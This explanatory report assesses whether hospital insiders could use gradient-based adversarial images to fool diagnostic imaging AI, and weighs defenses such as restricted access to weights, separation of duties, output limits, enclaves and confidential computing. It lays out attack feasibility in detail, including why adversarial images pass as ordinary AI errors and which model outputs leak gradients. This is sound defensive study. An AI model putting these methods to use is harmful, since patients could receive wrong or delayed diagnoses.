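*When Background Matters* altered images within a budget of 16 grey levels, using four versions of the public encoder CLIP as surrogates, and tested them on six vision-language models. A language model scored how well each attack produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The average score was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, two general models with public weights, and 0.68 for the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision.

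Attacks transferred less well to Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro (just under 0.5) and to the medical model MedVLM-R1 (0.39). The paper suggests that these two models resist attacks better because they reason before they answer. But they also differ from the others in size, training and possibly image encoder, so the cause is uncertain. Newer versions have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score also rose with the budget. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was 0.43 with 4 grey levels, 0.57 with 8 and 0.74 with 16. For MedVLM-R1, it rose from 0.25 to 0.39 over the same range. Loughzali and colleagues, who had the exact weights of LLaVA-Med's image tokenizer, made nearly all of that model's answers wrong with only 4 grey levels. The two studies measured success differently, but the comparison suggests that exact knowledge of the image-reading component still lets an attacker succeed with much less visible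 change.

An automated judge assigned these scores, which don't measure the share of patients who would receive a wrong diagnosis. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, which counted incorrect classifications, the attack succeeded against BioMedLlama-Vision more than 90 percent of the time. The attack also needs enough background to alter, so according to the paper it will probably work less well on pathology slides, where tissue often fills the image.

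Developers can reduce transfer by changing the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested general models whose encoders had undergone large-scale adversarial training. These models were 10 to 12 percent more accurate than the closest alternatives against attack images made on several surrogates at once. The tests used everyday photographs, so it is unknown how large the benefit would be for medical scans.

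## Is a gradient attack by hospital staff a realistic threat?

Whether a gradient attack is realistic depends on who has access, what they want and how the hospital uses the result, as well as on the model. Six things have to be true:

1. Someone with legitimate access can compute useful gradients.
2. That person has a motive.
3. They have the skill to make an adversarial image, or can get help.
4. They can put the image where the deployed model will read it.
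5. The model's wrong output changes a decision.
6. No easier method would serve them as well.

The six conditions for an attack aren't independent. An engineer who runs the AI platform may have the model's weights, the skill and the ability to alter working copies of scans. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities, which would give 1.6 percent if each were 50 percent, can therefore understate the risk. A hospital's risk depends mostly on whether a few particular people meet several of the conditions at once.

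### Access to the model

Skeptics often assume that attackers have no access to the model. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, states that a real attacker lacks white-box access to a deployed model's gradients.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI, about 15 percent of them in health care. Each answered questions about one project. A third party could both obtain the model and control its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1 percent of cases. Without the requirement to obtain the model, the figure was 34.6 percent. Query limits were usually either strict or absent. Only 4.8 percent of participants allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that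 many published black-box attacks need.

The 4.1 percent figure covers only third parties, not employees. A company that keeps its model from every outsider still has engineers who can open the weights file. The survey is good evidence that outsiders seldom have exact gradients, but weak evidence about insiders' access.

A more relevant objection is that most hospital employees have no more access to the model than an outsider does. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They discuss a published attack in which a doctor or nurse looks at a patient's record without a valid reason and makes additional requests to mislead the hospital's model for flagging unusual access. The attack assumes full access to this model. Eykholt and colleagues ask how clinical staff would get that access, since IT staff would normally run such a system.

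They also question how much the attacker would know about other people's requests. The dataset has about 82,500 accesses a week, and even the partial-knowledge version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows roughly 24,700 of them, or about 30 percent. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 a week. With partial knowledge, the success rate for the covering requests also fell from 100 to 25 percent.

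Although this attack did not involve images, a radiographer who wanted a diagnostic model's gradients would face the same difficulty, but the model's engineers often would not.

An insider without the weights would need a surrogate model. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attacks. That estimate is probably too low for an insider who knows the architecture and has similar training data. Attacks built on independently trained copies succeeded much more often in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment.

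### Motive

Hospital staff have reasons to misuse their access, such as fraud or a grudge, but the people with a motive often lack access to the model's weights. For example, a clinician who could bill for an unnecessary procedure rarely has them. A vendor's engineer may have them, but rarely gains anything from one patient's diagnosis.

Raff and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why health institutions "do not yet seem to suffer" from such attacks. They think the benefit is low and the effort high, so criminals prefer ransomware. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), an article about new cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments, also focuses mainly on ransomware. Even an attacker interested in a hospital's AI might prefer the fraud detection in its payment systems, which Raff and colleagues mention as another possible target.

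This reasoning applies best to criminal groups, which want a method they can repeat at many hospitals. An insider with a grudge against one patient or employer doesn't need a method that works elsewhere, and a clinician with a financial motive could pay an engineer to help. The mismatch between motive and access probably makes attacks rare but doesn't rule them out.

### Skill

Few hospital employees have made an adversarial image. Raff and colleagues cite research showing that even most people who build AI systems know little about such attacks. But AI agents, which can write and run code by themselves, may now make up for this lack of knowledge.

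Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested agents on a defender's task. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions that described every algorithm in outline, but no working code. It had to write and run four tests:

- an FGSM attack
- an attempt to work out whose records were in the training data
- a check on whether the model's stated probabilities were accurate
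- a measure of how far patients' data lay from the model's decision boundary

It then had to combine the results into a security score. Three AI models each attempted six versions of the task three times, for a total of 54 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both earned perfect marks on all 18 of their runs, while the older GPT-4o did so on 11. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1, and Claude took about 25 minutes to go through all six versions. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when Eniolade ran the tests in June 2026.

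The study shows that someone with clear instructions no longer needs to know how to program a basic attack. It doesn't show that an agent could attack a hospital's imaging system. The instructions specified which attacks to use and how. The data were tables of numbers, either measurements of breast cells or eight facts about each intensive-care patient, and none of the models was a neural network. The agent could get a perfect mark without fooling anyone, as long as its results were close to the reference results.

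Some of the work would be easier if the target were a neural network. Eniolade's agents had to approximate the gradient with a surrogate because some of the models, such as random forests, have no usable gradient. Open-source libraries for testing models include the standard attacks, and Eykholt and colleagues used one of them in their experiments.

Lack of skill is therefore a weak safeguard and will probably become weaker. But an agent can't give its user the weights, the details of the image conversion or permission to write to the archive.

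### Getting the image to the model

People who have the model's weights can seldom write to the clinical archive, and an attacker who wants to alter a new scan may have only a few minutes before the AI analyzes it. These are serious obstacles in a hospital that gives these two kinds of access to different staff and secures its network.

*Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu et al., 2021) lists known weaknesses of hospital PACS installations, including default passwords, missing encryption, late security updates and easy access for insiders. It also describes an authorized test in which researchers connected a small computer to a hospital's system and intercepted scans and staff passwords. The researchers published that test in 2019, and security may have improved since, but insiders have an advantage because they are already in the building or on the network.

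Staff who administer the AI platform may already have access to a working copy of the model, since the platform holds these copies. How realistic the attack is therefore depends more on this access than on skill or motive. In a well-run hospital, only a handful of people may have it.

### Whether a wrong output changes a decision

In ordinary radiology, a person also reads the scan. The final version of the Royal College of Radiologists guidance, published in October 2026, still treats AI analysis as an addition to formal reporting. Mangaokar and colleagues argue that this human reading makes conventional adversarial images ineffective, because if the AI reports a disease, the radiologist can see that the X-ray still looks healthy. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) similarly suggests that experts may easily catch attacks that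 use invisible noise, because the AI's answer doesn't match what the image shows.

This assumes that the radiologist reads the scan in time and isn't swayed by the AI. Automated triage can delay the reading. If the AI misses a collapsed lung, the scan may stay in the ordinary queue, and the radiologist may read it correctly but too late. An emergency physician may also act before the radiologist reads the scan, as could happen in the Mardin hospital. But if a radiologist reads every scan soon after it arrives, a false negative does little more than remove the AI's help.

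*No Evidence of Disease* studies how adversarial scans can manipulate models that write chest CT reports. A radiologist who edits an AI-written draft may be more likely to overlook a mistake than one who writes the report from scratch.

Outside the radiology department, the process may not involve a radiologist. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot program that uses AI to approve treatments under Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition, was refused a steroid injection three times, and learned on the third refusal that AI had made the decision. This case did not involve scans, but it shows that an AI output can decide whether a patient gets care.

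Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that insurers may also use algorithms to check diagnoses before paying for treatment. If such a system reads scans, a dishonest clinic could easily deliver an altered one, because it submits the image itself. But the clinic's staff are outsiders with no legitimate access to the insurer's model, so they would need a surrogate. The people who have the model's weights work for the insurer or its vendor and may have no say in which images the clinic submits.

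An insider threat is therefore most plausible where the hospital's own AI affects care before any person reads the scan.

### Easier routes

Even an insider who meets all the other conditions may have a simpler option. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from three real-world case studies that attackers use simple tactics against AI systems. One case study covered fake web pages designed to steal passwords, and Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 such pages that evaded detection. According to Eykholt and colleagues, none of the attackers used a published attack algorithm. They blurred or cropped parts of the page, or misspelled words.

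*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who computed gradients. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection makes the same point about that field.

This evidence is mainly about outsiders. Someone who makes fake web pages usually doesn't have the detector's weights, and can easily try many versions until one works. An insider may have exact gradients and only one attempt, which makes a gradient attack relatively more attractive. But insiders also tend to have a wider choice of simple methods than outsiders. The table compares the main ones, and its entries are inferences from how the systems work.

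| Route | Access needed | Effect on the AI result | Effect on a radiologist who reads the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Gradients, and a way to alter the image | Wrong | Usually none, apart from the influence of the AI result |
| Visible tampering | A way to alter the image | Often wrong | Often misled |
| Changing the AI's output | Control of the AI platform | Wrong | Usually none, apart from the influence of the AI result |
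| Editing the report | Rights to the patient's record | None | None, but later readers of the report may be misled |

Raff and colleagues' main argument against white-box attacks in medicine is that altering a scan without anyone noticing takes considerably more effort than changing the medical record to achieve the same result. This is convincing if the insider can edit records and other staff will rely on the text, but less so if the insider is an engineer without access rights to the record, or if the AI makes its decision before a report exists.

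For technical staff, interfering with the AI itself is the more obvious alternative. Eykholt and colleagues accept that IT staff could carry out the attack on the record-access model, but point out that these staff could bypass the model entirely. Similarly, an engineer who controls a diagnostic AI platform might be able to replace its result without calculating anything. This is probably the best argument against expecting a gradient attack from the people with the most access.

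An insider who could falsify the result directly might still prefer a gradient attack, because a falsified result would not match the image. If someone ran the model again, it would give a different answer, which would suggest that a person had interfered. An adversarial image gives the same wrong answer each time, so colleagues could take it for an ordinary AI error. An insider who can alter images but not results would also have to attack through the image.

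Visible tampering changes what the scan appears to show, so it can fool both the AI and the radiologist. Mangaokar and colleagues built a system that adds signs of disease to a patient's chest X-ray or retinal photograph while preserving features specific to that patient. It uses an image generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN), which was trained on public data, and it needs no access to the diagnostic model. The medical professionals in their study could not distinguish the fake images from real ones.

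Zhou and colleagues tested the same idea on mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained one GAN to remove signs of cancer and another to insert them, then ran the altered images through an AI model they had also trained. Of the 363 images the AI had first classified correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1 percent) after they were altered. These included 42 of the 44 images with signs of cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with signs inserted. The AI was only moderately accurate on the unaltered images, missing 30 of the 74 cancers.

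Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and labeled each one real, fake or uncertain. They weren't told how many were fake, and they did not make a diagnosis. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed alongside, and judged a new set of 440. These are the percentages they identified correctly:

| Reader's experience | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
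|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 13 years | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 years | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 7 years | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| Less than 1 year | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

The readers spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes before training and between 27 and 70 percent afterward. Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years caught more fakes but also rejected more real images. After training, the least experienced reader doubted real images more often than fake ones.

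Radiologists in a clinic may do worse, because they would have no reason to look for fakes. But they would have the patient's history, earlier scans and full-resolution images, none of which the study provided. The study is also weak evidence on whether radiologists can see the faint patterns that gradient attacks add, because its fakes showed changes to the breast tissue itself.

For an insider who wants a radiologist to make the wrong diagnosis, visible tampering is the better method. A gradient attack has an advantage only when the AI's output matters by itself and the scan must still look right if a person checks it later. Both conditions would hold for a triage system that delays one patient's scan, or for an automated claim check if an auditor might later look at the image. Even then, the attack makes sense only if the insider cannot or will not change the AI's output directly. These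 circumstances are narrow, but they may become more common if hospitals allow AI to act without prompt human review.

### The record of real incidents

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a hospital insider using gradients to alter a patient's scan, and there appears to be no confirmed case of an outsider doing so.

The closest reported case comes from AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an anonymous web article about a National Health Service (NHS) trust in the east of England. It says that an attacker altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks, using one universal perturbation of at most four grey levels to make the AI miss findings. The article calls the incident "confirmed" and says that the trust notified regulators. But it names neither the trust nor the AI vendor, and no regulator, hospital or established news organization appears to have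 corroborated it.

The account of how the attack was detected is also odd. According to the article, the perturbation produced confident negative results, yet the vendor supposedly noticed the attack because too many scores fell in the middle of the range. Even if the story is true, it is not evidence of an insider attack, because the attack is attributed to a compromised service account (a login that software uses) rather than a member of staff.

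Most confirmed attacks on AI in other fields have been simpler than gradient attacks. Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known examples, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. None involved medical AI, and several were demonstrations by researchers. The clearest crime was a tax fraud in China, where attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and obtained $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as closer to a brute-force attack, because the fraudsters could keep submitting images until one passed.

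Experts who warn about corrupted medical data also tend to describe it as a future problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports a talk by the radiologist Renato Cuocolo, who imagined an extortionist slipping fake data into a hospital's system and demanding payment to reveal which data were genuine. Karolinska Institutet (2026), in an interview about poisoned training data, says the research aims to strengthen safeguards "before real incidents occur".

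The lack of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence that these attacks are rare, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, because ransomware victims receive a demand for money. Diagnostic AI makes errors every day, and a hospital that doesn't check for altered images could easily mistake an attack for one of them.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

A hospital could ask its vendor for a model trained to resist adversarial images. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary images, so the loss of accuracy may not be worthwhile if attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate how common attacks must be to justify it.

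Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. Let p be the share of images that attackers have altered, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model misreads altered images only as often as it misreads any others, which is 1 − A + z. The two models cost the same when

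cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of errors with the ordinary model, and the right side is the cost with the robust one. Rearranging gives

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

Here the left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its additional ordinary errors cost. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

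z = Apcₐ / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. A robust model is then worth using only if it loses less accuracy than Ap. For a model with 95 percent accuracy and attacks on 1 percent of images, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate.

An attack by hospital staff would be much rarer than 1 in 100 but might cost more than an ordinary error. The table keeps the accuracy at 95 percent and varies the other two values:

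| Share of images attacked | Cost of an attack error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest acceptable loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.00095 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 0.0095 |

A rare attack can therefore justify almost the same sacrifice as a common one if each success does enough harm. With attacks on 1 image in 100,000 and errors that do 1,000 times as much harm, the limit is 0.94 points, nearly the same as in the first row.

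Both values probably favor the robust model. At the assumed attack rate, a hospital that analyzes 100,000 scans a year would expect one attack a year, but no hospital has publicly confirmed one. A cost ratio of 1,000 is also hard to justify by harm to the patient alone, because a collapsed lung missed by accident can be as dangerous as one hidden deliberately. The ratio could still be well above 1, because an attacker can choose a case where the error will do the most damage, whereas many ordinary errors are harmless or corrected in time. A deliberate attack could also lead to lawsuits and a loss of trust.

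Robust models often lose much more than 0.94 points of accuracy. When Eykholt and colleagues trained a network on small everyday photographs, adversarial training reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.07 to 82.60 percent, a loss of about 10.5 points. At an attack rate of 1 in 100,000, an error caused by an attack would have to be nearly 13,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify that loss. The robust network still misread almost half of the images altered with PGD, so it is too optimistic to assume that attacks on a robust model fail. The loss may differ for medical scans.

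The formula leaves out the cost of training, and Raff and colleagues say that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. They recommend that most organizations first change the system around the model to make attacks less likely. For a hospital, this mainly means restricting who can obtain gradients and who can alter images. A restriction that halves the number of attacks also halves their expected cost, without making the model less accurate for other patients.

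## Controls on who can obtain the model's gradients

Restricting who can obtain gradients starts with protecting the weights file, because anyone who copies it can compute exact gradients on a computer outside the hospital's control. A model with 88 million parameters takes up about 350 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so the file fits on a USB stick.

### Weights files and backups

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job needs. For a weights file, this usually means read access for the program that runs the model and for the one or two engineers who install updates. Radiologists, radiographers and PACS administrators don't need access. This rule prevents nearly everyone in the hospital from obtaining exact gradients and has almost no effect on clinical work, since the model runs as before.

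Access to the model's weights is hard to control because copies may exist in the AI server's nightly backup, on a test server, or in the vendor's installation package. A hospital that restricts only the live file may leave an identical one open to everyone who manages backups. Encrypting the file and giving the key to someone outside the backup team solves most of this problem, because backup operators can then store and restore the file without reading it. However, restoring the AI during an outage at night then depends on reaching the person with the key. An emergency account can unlock the file, as long as a second person gets an alert whenever someone uses the account.

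Encrypting the stored model file doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. An ordinary processor needs them unencrypted, so an administrator with full control of the server may be able to copy them from memory.

### Keeping the weights and the images apart

Separation of duties means splitting risky combinations of access between people. Here, the most important permissions to separate are read access to the model's weights and write access to images. One person is most likely to have both on the AI platform.

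A hospital or vendor can split the platform into two parts. One fetches scans, converts them and holds the working copies, while the other holds the weights and runs the model. Engineers who maintain the model then have no permission to change clinical images, and those who maintain the imaging part cannot read the weights. An engineer investigating why the model misread an X-ray can work on a read-only copy.

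After this split, one engineer can no longer both compute an exact alteration and deliver it. Two engineers working together still can, and so can anyone with full control of the machines that run both parts, such as a cloud provider's administrator. The split also needs enough staff. If one engineer covers the whole platform at weekends, a strict split could leave the AI out of service until Monday. A small hospital might instead require a second person's approval before anyone gets both kinds of access, and withdraw the access after a few hours.

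### Services that return only a result

A vendor can also keep the weights on its own computers and let the hospital send images and receive results. Nobody at the hospital can then compute exact gradients, whatever their account privileges.

Running the model on servers outside the hospital moves the insider risk to the vendor, whose engineers still have the weights, and to any cloud company the vendor uses. It also makes the hospital's AI depend on an internet connection and sends patients' images outside the building. The hospital's researchers can still measure accuracy, but they must rely on the vendor to run a gradient attack as a security test or draw a pixel-level saliency map.

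### Scores, saliency maps and repeated queries

People without the weights may still learn about the gradient from the model's outputs. Each type of output has a different use, so a hospital can decide who receives what:

| Output | What it reveals about the gradient | Who would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Little per query | Few clinical users |
| Probability in whole percentages | Some, with larger changes to the image | Clinicians who weigh uncertain results |
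| Score with many decimals | Much more per query | Mainly researchers |
| Coarse heat map | The rough location of the evidence | Radiologists who check the AI's reasoning |
| Signed value for every pixel | The gradient itself, for that scan | Mainly researchers and engineers |

The last column contains inferences about typical work. If they are right, a clinical viewer does not need signed pixel values or long decimals, and removing them would do little harm. Removing heat maps would be a mistake in many hospitals, because a marking in an odd place can warn a radiologist that the AI is wrong.

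Hiding scores limits research. Damar and Yaman, for example, needed the Mardin system's lower scores to test whether a lower threshold would suit their patients better. A hospital can release full scores for an approved study and keep them out of everyday software.

Limiting how often the model analyzes the same examination, or images nearly identical to it, restricts an attacker more than limiting the hospital's total queries. A hospital that analyzes 100,000 scans a year sends the model about 274 a day, so the 1,117 queries that Ilyas and colleagues' method needed on average amount to about four days of traffic. A limit on total volume would have to be too high to stop an attacker who spreads queries over time. An X-ray normally goes through the AI once, so the limit per examination can be much lower, such as three queries.

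To limit queries on near-identical images, the hospital needs software that recognizes them, and it must exempt researchers who study the effect of noise or image quality. The limit does not stop an attacker with a good surrogate model, because that attacker doesn't need to query the hospital's model.

### Logs and model exports

Logging makes misuse easier to trace and may discourage it, but it does not restrict access. The most useful event to record is someone copying or exporting the weights, because the hospital's logs do not cover what happens to the file on another computer. Gradient calculations on the hospital's own server are less useful to record because they are often ordinary engineering work.

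Exports should also be rare enough for a person to review each one. The reviewer can ask who needed the copy, where it went and when it will be deleted. Reviewing exports takes far less time than reading a record of every analysis. The reviewer should be someone other than the engineers who make the exports, and the log should be on a system those engineers cannot change. Unlogged copies remain a problem, including any made before the hospital began keeping records.

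### Research copies

Giving researchers a separately trained model instead of the deployed weights denies them the exact gradients, but it may not reduce the danger much, because attacks developed on independently trained copies often work on the deployed model too. A research copy protects better if its architecture, pretraining and training images also differ from those of the deployed model.

The more the copy differs from the deployed model, the less researchers can learn about the deployed model from it. A study of whether the AI misses more disease in women than in men, for example, has to use the deployed model. It needs only the model's outputs, so researchers can submit images through a controlled service. They can use a different model for work that requires gradients.

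A hospital can track which weights files contain the same model by recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if any weight changes. This is more reliable than using version numbers, because files with the same hash contain the same model, whatever their names. Models with different hashes may still have similar gradients, because even a brief update changes the hash.

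### When someone changes jobs

Closing an account when a person leaves or moves to another role stops them from making new copies. This takes little effort, though it can interrupt the work of research fellows with several short contracts. Vendors' engineers are harder to track, because the hospital may not know one has left unless the vendor reports it.

Closing an insider's account doesn't recover a file they have already taken. The old gradients stay exact until the vendor replaces the model, and they may still be close if the new model is trained from the previous weights. After a suspected theft, the vendor therefore has a reason to retrain from a different starting point, although this costs more and requires new clinical tests.

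### Pelta and trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area, often called an enclave, designed so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. It could therefore protect the weights in a running server's memory, where file permissions don't help.

*Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) proposed using enclaves in federated learning, where a dishonest participant could copy the shared model from memory. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) then tested the defense on more models and attacks.

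They designed Pelta for TrustZone, a type of TEE in Arm processors. A TrustZone enclave may have no more than 30 megabytes of memory, while large image models often need over 500, so Pelta hides only the layers closest to the image. The process has four steps:

1. The image enters the enclave.
2. The enclave runs the first layers and keeps their weights and intermediate results.
3. The remaining layers run in ordinary memory and produce the answer.
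4. If the software runs back-propagation, the participant can read the gradient for the visible layers, but the last part of the calculation, which leads to the pixels, stays in the enclave.

Suppose the three-pixel toy model has two layers. The first computes u₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂ and u₂ = 2x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the pixel values. The second computes the score, 0.5u₁ + 1.5u₂ − 2. The score and its gradient of 2, −1 and 3 are the same as before. An attacker who sees only the second layer knows that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of u₁. The gradient for the second pixel is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, but the enclave hides the −2, so the attacker doesn't know whether to brighten or darken that pixel.

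Hiding only a middle layer would not work, because training needs correct gradients on both sides of it, and a participant could read them in the layers closer to the input image.

The hidden part can be very small. In the largest vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, the hidden part was 1.34 percent of the model and needed about 15 megabytes. In the largest convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, it was less than 0.01 percent and needed about 0.3 megabytes.

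Queyrut and colleagues tested models on three collections of everyday images, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each. To replace the hidden calculation, the attacker used random values to enlarge the visible gradient to the size of the image. The table shows the percentages of CIFAR-10 images that three of the models still classified correctly, without and then with Pelta. For FGSM, PGD and APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size), the budget was about 8 grey levels if brightness ran from 0 to 1.

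| Attack | Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | ResNet-164 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.2 → 99.3 | 30.0 → 78.7 | 84.8 → 90.9 |
| PGD | 1.2 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 82.7 | 0.0 → 74.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 → 99.1 | 0.0 → 96.0 | 0.0 → 98.0 |
| APGD | 0.0 → 90.6 | 0.0 → 60.0 | 0.0 → 57.3 |

Pelta protected the transformer well, but APGD still fooled the two convolutional networks on at least 40 percent of images. Queyrut and colleagues think the visible gradient in such networks keeps some of the image's layout, so enlarging it gives the attacker useful information. They suggest hiding more layers. Many medical classifiers are convolutional, including the ResNet-50 models that the Ma and Finlayson teams attacked, so the convolutional results may be more relevant to hospitals.

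Another test paired a transformer with a convolutional network, one of which was chosen at random to classify each image. On larger photographs, an attack aimed at both models reduced the pair's accuracy to 10.8 percent. Shielding both raised it to 87.0 percent. When only the transformer was shielded, the attack concentrated on the unshielded convolutional network, whose accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. A hospital that pairs models this way would need to shield both.

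### What Pelta assumes

Queyrut and colleagues simulated an enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attacker, rather than attacking a real one, so they assumed that the hardware works perfectly. They also excluded side channels, which are indirect clues to what a processor is doing, such as timing or power use. An insider who can enter the server room is better placed than most attackers to measure these.

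The simulated attacker was also fairly weak. A stronger attacker could train a substitute for the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues left this attack for future work, but they argue that it would be hard because the attacker knows nothing about the first layers and has little time before the shared model changes.

Both arguments are less convincing in medicine. Many medical models start from a public pretrained network, so their hidden layers may resemble ones that anyone can download. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a developer can avoid it by training its own first layers, but the developer would then lose some of the benefit of pretraining. As for time, Chang and colleagues note that models in hospitals' regulated systems are rarely updated, which gives an attacker longer to work.

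Pelta also doesn't protect against black-box attacks. An insider can compute gradients on a surrogate model, use them to craft adversarial examples, and rely on those examples transferring to the shielded model. The defense therefore makes a federated partner a grey-box attacker but doesn't remove the threat.

It would probably have little effect on clinical use. Queyrut and colleagues report that moving data in and out of an enclave usually takes between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds, though they did not measure Pelta's own speed. Training would slow down more, because the enclave must also compute and release updates for the hidden layers. Radiologists could keep using heat maps such as Grad-CAM, which need only the late layers, but researchers would lose pixel-level saliency maps.

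### Confidential computing in 2026

Pelta's memory is limited because it runs on small devices. As of 2026, a server can run a whole diagnostic model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an approach called confidential computing. Current server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine, and Nvidia's data-center chips have had a similar mode since the H100 generation.

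The vendor sends the weights encrypted. When the server starts, its hardware signs a statement of which software the server has loaded, a process called remote attestation. The vendor's key service checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. The hospital's administrators can then start, stop and update the server without reading the weights.

This control removes more access than Pelta does, because it hides even the late layers. The vendor's engineers who write and approve the software keep their access, as does everyone who can see the outputs. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because engineers can no longer freely inspect the running model.

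Confidential computing is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that prove a TEE is genuine. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a remote administrator than against someone who can open the server. A hospital that uses it on its own premises still needs to control who enters the server room.

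### Personalized federated models

A federated project can adapt the model to each hospital so that partners don't receive an exact copy. In tests by Kim and colleagues, this reduced accuracy considerably and gave only limited protection against a partner's attack.

The protection is limited because the method trains three component models that all participants share. Each participant's own model is a weighted mixture of these components, so a partner lacks only the proportions in which another participant combines them.

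Adding adversarial training made personalization more effective. On everyday photographs, accuracy under a partner's attack rose to 0.48, compared with 0.30 for a single shared model that was also adversarially trained, and collusion between partners no longer helped the attack much. But accuracy on unaltered images fell to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the shared model. On photographs of faces, the personalized and shared models were equally accurate on unaltered images, so the loss of accuracy depends on the data.

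A simpler way to personalize the shared model is for each participant to continue training it on local data. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this made the model steadily harder for partners to attack, but too much extra training reduced accuracy because the model overfitted the local data.

Personalization suits hospitals whose patient populations differ. When Kim and colleagues made the participants' data more alike, personalized models became less accurate, and those without adversarial training also became easier to attack. Each hospital would also have its own model to test and maintain, and a commercial product could need separate evidence of safety for every version. Personalization is therefore a reasonable extra measure for a project that already wants local models, but a poor reason on its own to give up a more accurate shared model.

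### Hidden gradients and robust models

None of these access controls makes the model less sensitive to small changes. In the earlier linear example, the worst alteration of one grey level lowered the score by 1.97, enough to change the decision. Hiding the weights makes that alteration harder to find but no less effective. In a robust model, even the worst alteration of that size might lower the score by only 0.5, so knowing the weights would not help an attacker limited to one grey level.

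Researchers have long distrusted defenses that only obscure the gradient. Some earlier defenses inserted a step that blocks back-propagation, such as a sharp threshold, but an attacker could get around it by replacing that step with a smooth approximation. Queyrut and colleagues accept that this method also threatens Pelta, but argue that it gets harder as the enclave hides more of the model.

A vendor that tests its model with gradients hidden may report high resistance to attack when it has only measured how hard the gradients are to obtain. The tester should therefore have the weights, even if no clinical user will. A single stolen weights file would also end the secrecy, giving the thief exact gradients until the vendor replaces the model.

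### What the law requires

The law does not explicitly require most of these controls. In the United States, health-data law requires hospitals to protect patient data, while device law makes manufacturers responsible for the product's security. The EU's AI Act also places its security duties mainly on the manufacturer.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it protect the weights? | Status in December 2026 |
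|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Hospitals and companies that handle patient data for them | Indirectly, on systems with patient data | In force |
| Proposed revision of the Security Rule | The same organizations | Indirectly | Still a proposal |
| Device cybersecurity law and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance (US) | Manufacturers | As part of the device | Law in force, guidance not binding |
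| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Mainly manufacturers | Yes, in general terms | Not yet applicable to medical devices |

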